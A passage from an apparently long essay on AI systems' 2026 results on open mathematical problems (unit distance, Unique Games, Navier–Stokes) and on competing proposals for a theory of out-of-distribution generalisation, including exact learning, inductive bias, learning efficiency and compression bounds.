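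The disproof therefore reached a new answer by combining known ideas in a new way, with little sign of a new technique. The answer also went against the prevailing opinion in the literature. Arul Shankar, another of the mathematicians, noted that the model was trying to construct a counterexample in most of its chain of thought. A model that only repeated what experts had written would more likely have tried to prove the conjecture.

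The mathematician Timothy Gowers, also one of the group, suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest useful list of hints takes $k$ bits to write down, and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t,$$

because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. This adapts Kolmogorov complexity by putting an expert in place of the universal computer. For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample. Another, from Sawin, would be to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and quite a bit shorter than for Guth and Katz's earlier proof about a related problem of Erdős.

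Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts, given similar time, would have found the counterexample themselves. But she adds that nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble that group without the model's proof. On this view, the model's advantage came more from the approaches it tried and the range of fields it covered than from the depth of any one step.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

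The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, provides better evidence for a new technique. It concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a few values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the other's. For example, if the values are 0, 1 and 2, and counting wraps from 2 back to 0, the rules might be $y=x+1$, $z=y+1$ and $x=z+1$. Setting $x=0$, $y=1$ and $z=2$ satisfies all three. If the last rule were $x=z+2$, no choice of values would satisfy more than two.

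It is easy to check whether all the rules can hold at once, by picking a value for one variable and following the rules. Under the conjecture, the problem becomes very hard once a few rules may fail. Specifically, the conjecture is that for any small $\varepsilon$, given enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where some choice satisfies a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules from puzzles where no choice satisfies more than a share $\varepsilon$. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would give efficient methods for thousands of other problems that most researchers believe have none.

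OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, along with hundreds of other results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson. Proofs in this area often write each variable's value in a code, a long and redundant string that a test can check by reading only a few symbols. The standard choices are the long code and the short code. According to Moshkovitz, the new proof instead "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built up recursively.

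If that is right, the proof contains a new technique, though its overall plan of combining a code with a test is familiar. Human mathematicians were also inventing codes for such problems. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had devised a new code to prove the 4-to-1 games conjecture, a weaker related statement. They rushed to release their 95-page paper in September after friends told them of rumours about OpenAI's proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

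Moshkovitz, writing on the evening of the release, found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and complained that many citations were irrelevant. Aaronson remarked the next day that people had so far understood hardly any of the released proofs. A computer had checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a machine can verify. That leaves little doubt that the proof is correct, but tracing the origin of the code it uses takes people who know the literature. Moshkovitz also suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists.

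### Navier–Stokes and a disputed method

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a Lean version, that such a flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*.

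The answer was new, but the origin of the method is in dispute. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reported that researchers at New York University and Anthropic accused OpenAI of exploiting leaked details of their work. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, told Live Science in September that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

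The question, in Gowers's terms, is whether someone supplied a hint. If OpenAI's staff had heard an outline and passed it to the agents, the agents would still have completed a proof that nobody had finished, but the main idea would have come from a person. If they hadn't, the agents found the method independently at about the same time as a team of specialists. The proof is equally correct in both cases, so checking it can't show which one happened.

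In November, Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* that Buckmaster and Alpöge had since gone further, proving breakdown without any outside force. They relied heavily on AI, so this result doesn't separate the human contribution from the machine's either.

| Result | New answer | New combination | New technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Yes, against the common view | Yes | Little sign of one |
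| Unique Games | Yes | Hard to judge from the paper | Probably, a new code |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | Depends on the disputed origin | Depends on the disputed origin |

AI systems also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow called the VP ≠ VNP result the year's most important in computational complexity so far.

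### Many attempts and a good filter

A system that usually fails can still deliver a correct proof. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds, independently of the others. After 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{10{,}000},$$

or more than 99.99%. On average ten attempts are right and 9,990 are wrong, so everything depends on picking out the right ones. A perfect checker does this. A checker that lets through 1% of the wrong proofs would accept about 100 of them along with the ten correct ones, and only one accepted proof in eleven would be right.

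Checking single steps saves even more work, as the block-by-block feedback in Rajaraman and colleagues' curriculum did. Filtering is one reason models can fail at long puzzles and still solve open problems. The Tower of Hanoi tests usually asked for hundreds of correct moves in a single answer, whereas a mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard any number of failed drafts.

Repetition alone is not enough, though, because there are far more possible texts than any computer could try. Making 10,000 attempts helps only if the model already assigns correct proofs a probability not much below one in 10,000. The model's training must therefore have narrowed the possibilities that far, even for a proof nobody had written. This is a form of generalisation, even if most of the model's attempts are wrong.

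The amount of search also varied enormously. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous running. Most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service at the time. Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the unit distance model didn't use Lean either. For these results, the model must have detected many of its own mistakes while working.

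OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers in the October release because of a misplaced minus sign, and Huxiu reports that it repaired another 14 the day after the release. People found these errors within days, so the total could be higher. By 9 October, OpenAI had Lean versions of about 42% of the papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A person still has to confirm that each Lean statement means the same as the claim in the paper. Johan Commelin, who directs a large library of Lean proofs, said that some of the statements appeared to be weaker.

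### Research that no proof checker can grade

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, and the October papers without a Lean version show how hard it is to judge results without such a check. Mihalis Dafermos, a Princeton expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that he couldn't point to a specific flaw in several papers in his field because the writing was too vague to meet the standard of a proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the whole release as something like raw data for now.

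Wood expects that AI will often convince people that a proof is correct more easily than it produces a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians are underprepared for this. When no program can check the result, much more depends on how a model works and how well it judges its own drafts.

Reusing existing ideas wouldn't necessarily be a weakness in such research, since the unit distance proof made brilliant use of them. A model could do more harm by stopping at its first attempt, which gives up the benefit of search, or by rating its own work above something better, which makes it a poor judge of what to keep. In mathematics, many agents and a proof checker can make up for both faults, but for a historical essay or a market report, the only check outside the model is a human reader.

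The mathematical results are therefore weak evidence that AI systems are equally capable in research that only people can judge. Such research can also be hard for reasons that have little to do with unfamiliarity, such as vague instructions or the need to judge well what readers want to know.

### Successes without a control

A single correct proof of an open problem refutes the claim that a system can only reproduce proofs from its training data. It is much weaker evidence of how often the system would succeed on other problems. Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and a famous success attracts more attention than the failures in the same collection.

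Some figures on failures exist. OpenAI's October release includes statistics on the problems it attempted. After the unit distance proof, OpenAI also measured how often its models solved that problem with different amounts of computation. But it chose the problem because a model had already solved it, so the success rate will tend to be higher than for open problems in general.

Mathematicians can avoid this bias by choosing the problems in advance and counting every outcome. The Washington Post describes First Proof, a test led by mathematicians that reached its second round in 2026. Such tests can measure how reliable a model is, but not how close the problems are to its training data. Subbarao Kambhampati could still attribute a success to approximate retrieval of techniques, because papers on infinite towers of fields were available to train on.

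A developer could test that explanation with the two-copy experiment suggested for ARC-AGI, training one copy without those papers. If that copy still solved the unit distance problem, it must have rebuilt a missing part itself. But removing every text that uses the same ideas would be difficult.

Gowers's hints could be the basis for an experiment that needs no new training. Researchers could give a model an open problem that people have only just solved, first without help and then with one hint at a time, and record how often it succeeds. For example, if the success rate jumped from almost zero to one half after the hint to let the degree grow, the model would have had the techniques but rarely combined them without that hint.

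## Arguments for and against a new learning theory

Developers had no theory of when a network will succeed outside its training distribution, yet they built the systems that solved these open problems. Several groups of researchers want such a theory, but they propose different changes.

| Proposal | What would change |
|---|---|
| György and colleagues | The goal, from a low average error to a right answer for every valid input |
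| Reizinger and colleagues | The object of study, from the size of the test loss to which of many models with the same loss training produces |
| Aaronson and colleagues | The assumptions about the world that connect the training examples to the test |

It is possible to accept one of these proposals without the others. For example, someone building an image classifier may need better assumptions about how photographs vary, but has little use for exactness because no exact rule defines a dog.

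### Right answers to every valid input

György and colleagues limit their demand to deductive reasoning. They accept that no learner can cope with every new source of data when only examples define the right answer, as in speech recognition. In arithmetic and logic, the rules determine the answer to every well-formed question, so it makes sense to ask a model to get every answer right. They think many developers already want this. When a model fails a new benchmark, its developers usually add similar examples, retrain it and look for the next failure, which suggests that they want more than a low average error on one fixed distribution.

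Exact learning has its own theory, almost as old as PAC learning. In the model Angluin described in 1988, the learner can ask for the right answer for an input of its choice, or propose a rule and receive an input on which the rule fails. Suppose the unknown rule answers yes for every whole number from some cut-off between 0 and 100,000 upwards. The learner can find the cut-off in at most 17 questions by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. With random examples, it would have to draw both the cut-off and the number just below it, each of which comes up about once in 100,000 draws.

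A language model can't learn entirely in this way because it also has to learn the language people use to ask questions, so a teacher controls only part of its training data. György and colleagues still expect a change of goal to lead to new methods. They point to statistics, where the problem of making reliable estimates from data with extreme values led to new algorithms.

Samiei and colleagues define reasoning as success on ever more complex problems, which leads them to nearly the same goal. They suggest that a model that could guarantee such success on a task would solve every instance of it.

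### Which of many equally good models training finds

Many different versions of a large network can fit the training data perfectly, but some of them do badly on new examples. For about a decade, theorists have asked why training usually finds one that does well. Reizinger and colleagues go further and consider what they call the saturation regime, in which different models also share the lowest possible test loss. They ask which of these models will result from training.

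They compare inductive bias to a probability assigned to each of these models, since training reaches some of them more often than others. Such a theory would have to predict a spread of results. For instance, it should explain why some of their networks trained on strings of a's and b's kept the counts of the two letters equal on nearly twice as many OOD prompts as others.

One proposed experiment concerns in-context learning, a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Researchers would add altered examples to a transformer's training data until it lost this ability, and record how many altered examples were needed. They would then train a second transformer to imitate the first one's text. If the second one did learn from its prompts, the cause would probably be the network's design or the training procedure, because the text it imitated wouldn't have shown the ability.

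### Assumptions about the world

Aaronson and colleagues start from the results of Valiant and others in the 1980s. Even if the training distribution, the test distribution, the examples and the set of available rules are all fixed, OOD generalisation can succeed or fail depending on which rules the learner favours by default, as in the red pixel example. They conclude that an explanation needs "some principle beyond those considered in 1980s computational learning theory".

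Their candidate principle is sparsity, a preference for rules that use few features, which works only if the relevant features behave in the test much as they did in training. They leave open whether other principles could serve the same purpose, and mention the margin, the distance between a classifier's boundary and the nearest training examples. György and colleagues' experiments with randomly drawn examples showed that a large margin isn't enough when the goal is exactness.

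### Measuring what extra data taught

If one system does better than another on an OOD test, it may have a better inductive bias or may have made better use of its data. Geisa and colleagues separate these explanations by comparing a learner with itself. Let $\mathcal{E}(S)$ be its expected error on a task after training on the data $S$, and $\mathcal{E}(S')$ its error after training on a larger collection $S'$. The learning efficiency is

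$$\mathrm{LE}(S,S') = \frac{\mathcal{E}(S)}{\mathcal{E}(S')}.$$

A value above 1 means the extra data helped with this task, and a value below 1 means the learner has forgotten something. For example, Moisio and colleagues' networks got 1.7% of their test sentences right before new kinds of sentence were added to the training data, and 92.4% afterwards. The error fell from 98.3% to 7.6%, so the learning efficiency was about 13. Adding more sentences of the original kinds gave a value close to 1.

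Geisa and colleagues also distinguish weak OOD learning, in which enough extra data reliably improves the result, from strong OOD learning, in which it brings the error arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. When training and test data share a distribution, weak and strong learning are equivalent, because boosting can turn a method that reliably beats guessing into an accurate one. When the distributions differ, weak learning no longer guarantees strong learning.

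In one example, the correct answer for a number between 0 and 1 is "no" up to a cut-off and "yes" above it. The cut-off is 0.6 in training but between 0.7 and 1 in the test. A learner that adopts 0.6 is wrong only on numbers between 0.6 and the test cut-off, so its error is 10% to 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the training data are the same whether the test cut-off is 0.7 or 0.9, so no amount of training data can bring the error close to zero in both cases.

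Here the rule itself changes between training and test, but the same gap can appear when the rule stays fixed. Suppose half the test is five-digit sums and half is six-digit sums. Training on five-digit examples is enough to get the first half right, which is far better than guessing, but those examples don't determine the answers to the second half.

An average can also hide failures. Suppose the test cut-off is 0.8, and the training data have a cut-off of either 0.7 or 0.1, with equal probability. The learner's error is then 10% or 70%, an average of 40%. Its learning efficiency compared with guessing is 1.25, although half the time the training data make it worse than guessing. Learning efficiency is useful for reporting results, but researchers can calculate it only after running the test.

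### Whether better models make exactness unnecessary

One objection to exact learning is that the present approach keeps working. György and colleagues concede that it might lead to exactness if developers add so many examples that the training data become a teaching set. Errors might also become so rare that models seem logical in practice. Many of the failures that György and colleagues cite come from older models, such as GPT-4's success rate of 0.6% on travel-planning problems, and they acknowledge that newer models often no longer have the reported problems. Progress in 2026 has strengthened this objection.

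They reply that rare errors matter when models act on their own and the stakes are high. A system that makes a billion decisions a day and gets one in a million wrong would make a thousand mistakes a day. An attacker can also search for the inputs on which it fails and use only those, in which case a low average error rate offers no protection.

This shows that some uses need more than good average performance. It doesn't show that the network itself has to be exact, because something outside it might catch the errors before they do harm. The reply is therefore strongest where nothing else can check the model's answer in time.

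### How anyone could verify exactness

Testing can rarely confirm that a network is correct on every input, even for a task as simple as comparing two binary numbers. In natural language, each question can also be worded in countless ways.

György and colleagues reply that developers can reduce the problem, for instance by requiring answers in a fixed format, searching systematically for inputs that make a model fail, or designing networks with proofs of correctness in mind. They add that designing a learner and confirming that it succeeded are separate problems, so exactness can guide the design even when nobody can confirm it. That is reasonable, but developers can easily estimate average error with a held-out test after every change to the training, and they have no comparable test for exactness.

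A finite test can determine how some learners behave on larger inputs. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) studies learners that choose each action by looking up their current situation in a table. If inputs up to a certain size bring up every situation in the table, correct behaviour on those inputs determines what the learner does on larger ones within its range. If a larger input brings up a new situation, there is another table that behaves identically on all the smaller inputs but gives a different answer on the larger one.

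Column addition illustrates both cases, and shows why a smaller test can establish the behaviour of a learner that remembers less. Suppose a machine works from right to left and remembers only the carry. The 10,000 sums of two two-digit numbers contain all 200 column rules, so testing the machine on them would establish how it adds the columns of numbers of any length. If the machine also counted the columns, it could pass every two-digit test and still might go wrong at the third column, which those tests don't cover.

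The result holds only if the learner's intermediate steps, as well as its answers, follow the right procedure, and if the tester knows what the learner can remember. A language model's attention covers the whole text, so a longer input can always introduce something new. The result is therefore more useful for designing learners than for testing them. Wei's adding network, in which each position takes input only from its neighbours, is close to the kind of learner it supports.

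### Leaving the logic to a proof checker

Another way to avoid errors is to let a learned model propose steps and have an ordinary program check them. György and colleagues give the example of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics. If the learned part fails, such a system takes longer but doesn't return a false proof. György and colleagues agree that this works when the problem is already written in symbols, as in formal mathematics or a board game.

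A question in ordinary language first has to be translated into symbols, usually by a model that is itself learned. In a 2025 system that György and colleagues cite, the OOD problem moved from reasoning to this translation step. The system's translations were correct 76% of the time on problems like those in its training and 46% of the time on others.

Those figures no longer reflect what translation can achieve. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) dates its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture to 18 October and the Lean version to the following day, so a research proof was translated into formal language within about a day.

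Translating a proof into Lean is easier to get right than translating a question, because Lean rejects a faulty proof and the model can try again, but it can't detect that a statement means something other than what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, so someone using them could prove that "a − b is never negative", although this is false in ordinary arithmetic.

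A mathematician can read one important statement carefully and leave the long proof to the checker, but nobody will read the formal version of each of the thousands of questions that people ask about their taxes. Everyday language also omits facts that a formal proof needs. From "all buildings have windows", a person concludes that a house has windows without being told that a house is a building. A translator has to add the missing fact, but only when that is justified. György and colleagues' reply is therefore much weaker for mathematics than it was, but it still holds for reasoning that starts from ordinary language.

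### The case that existing theory is enough

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He is responding to researchers' surprise that networks flexible enough to fit random labels still do well on real data. The VC dimension can't explain this, but Wilson says other results, some decades old, can.

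Wilson's explanation relies on soft inductive biases, which favour some rules without excluding the rest. For example, one can fit a curve with a formula that includes high powers of $x$, but penalise the higher powers more. The learner then picks a straight line if the data lie on one, but can still use the higher powers if they don't. According to Wilson, earlier experiments found that a soft preference for a symmetry often worked as well as building the symmetry into the network, and much better when the symmetry held only approximately.

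A bound based on this idea measures a rule by the space it takes to store. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $h$ satisfies

$$R_P(h) \le \hat R_P(h) + \sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R_P(h)$ is the average loss on $n$ independent training examples and $C(h)$ is the number of bits in a compressed copy of the rule. The number of parameters doesn't appear. A network that compresses to a million bits and trains on 100 million examples has, with 99% confidence, an expected loss at most 0.06 above its training loss, however many parameters it has.

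But $R_P(h)$ is still the loss on the training distribution. Suppose one program adds any two numbers and takes 1,000 bits, while another returns zero when either number has more than five digits and takes 1,050 bits. If both correctly add 100,000 random pairs of five-digit numbers, the bound limits their error on such pairs to about 6.0% and 6.1%. Both guarantees hold, but the second program gets every sum of two six-digit numbers wrong.

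A preference for short programs would lead to the right program here, but in the voting task that Abbe and colleagues studied, a preference for low-degree formulas led to the wrong formula. Soft inductive biases are thus a promising part of a theory of OOD generalisation, but the theory must also specify which kind of simplicity a network favours and when the true rule is simple in the same sense.

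Wilson disagrees with Reizinger and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Wilson explains why a flexible network can have a low test loss, while Reizinger and colleagues ask how the network behaves when test loss no longer determines its behaviour. Wilson also says that deep learning is not fully understood, and lists the broad success of in-context learning among its distinctive features.

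In *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, the statistician Weijie Su (2025) defends existing methods for a different reason. Su expects language models to remain black boxes because they are enormous, many different designs work about equally well, and practice advances faster than theory. When nobody can derive a system's behaviour from its parts, researchers can still study how its outputs depend on its inputs, as they often do in biology. Su therefore expects a "mosaic" of specialised methods instead of a single theory.

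One such method, conformal prediction, returns a set of answers that contains a correct one with a chosen probability. Its guarantee holds for any distribution, but in its basic form it requires new questions to come from the same distribution as the questions used to set it up. Like the classical bound, the guarantee no longer applies when that distribution changes.

### Extending the classical theory

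The impossibility results show that no theory can guarantee OOD generalisation without assumptions. A new theory can use assumptions that are more realistic or easier to check.

Recent positive theorems do this by adding assumptions to older methods:

| Result | Familiar part | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and colleagues | The classical bound with its VC dimension | A sparse rule, and relevant features that behave similarly in the test |
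| Abedsoltan and colleagues | Counting how many random examples cover every case | Tasks built from known operations, with every step visible |
| Liang and colleagues | Average loss on the training distribution | Familiar single steps, with everything needed for the next step written down |

The proof by Aaronson and colleagues makes only a small change to the classical one. It assumes that any set of inputs that makes up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the test distribution is at least $r$ times as common in training as in the test. A rule that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the test distribution must then be wrong on at least a share $r\varepsilon$ of the training distribution. The rest of the classical proof works with $r\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$. For sparse rules, which depend on only a few features, the assumption has to hold only for those features.

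They also cover the case in which no available rule is perfect. With enough examples, the rule with the fewest training mistakes satisfies, with high probability,

$$R_Q(h) \le \frac{\mathrm{opt} + \lambda}{r} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error that any available rule achieves on the training distribution, and $\lambda$ is again the lowest sum of training and test error for a single rule. If these are 1% and 3%, the bound is about 4% when the relevant features have the same distribution in training and test. If some combinations of their values are only a tenth as common in training as in test, the bound rises to about 40%.

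These theorems extend the classical theory without contradicting it. Geisa and colleagues describe their framework as a small change to existing definitions, and Reizinger and colleagues want to adapt the tools of statistical generalisation to new measures. Exact learning departs furthest from the classical theory, because good average performance can't establish it, but György and colleagues still prove their main limit with ordinary probability. The case for new goals and questions is therefore stronger than the case for discarding the old mathematics.

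### What a useful theory would predict

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls for a "learning mechanics" whose calculations, like those in physics, start from first principles and closely match experiments. Su doubts that anyone can derive the behaviour of the largest networks this way, but also wants models of their behaviour that data can refute. Both approaches can therefore be judged by predictions made before an experiment.

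The best-known predictions of this kind are scaling laws. One of them gives the pretraining loss as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training text and the other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from existing models. Developers can use it to forecast a larger model's loss before they pay for the training. According to Su, the steady improvement with size challenges classical theories, which expect it to level off once a model is complex enough for its data.

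A scaling law doesn't predict OOD generalisation, because models with nearly the same loss can behave differently on rare or impossible prompts. The scaling law also suggests that real language models haven't reached the saturation regime, since their loss still falls as they grow. Reizinger and colleagues' argument about rare prompts still holds in that case, because it requires only that two models have similar losses.

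Theories of OOD generalisation have so far had a mixed record on small networks:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Parity with seven secret positions takes about 139 training tasks (Abedsoltan and colleagues) | About 122 were enough |
| Addition will extend to longer numbers in a format that allows a short RASP-L program (Zhou and colleagues) | It did, for moderately longer numbers |
| Parity with a limited number of ones will extend to longer rows (the C-RASP conjecture) | It did not |

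A useful theory would have to make such predictions from things researchers can measure beforehand, whereas the domain adaptation bound needs correct answers from the test and the sparsity theorem requires knowing which features matter. The predictions also have to be narrow enough to be proved wrong, so a bound that allows an error of 100% would not qualify. They should also cover how much results vary between training runs.

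The 120 versions of SCAN that Moisio and colleagues generated would make a good test of a new learning theory. A theorist would receive the training sets and test commands, then forecast the accuracy on each version before anyone trained a network. The total variation distance does not distinguish these versions. A better theory would predict both the gain in accuracy from extra verbs and the loss when new sentence structures are added as well.

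The theory would then have to work on large models, which is far from certain, because Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained language models behaved differently from small transformers trained from scratch. It would also need the training data as an input, so for most commercial models, only the developer could use it to make forecasts.
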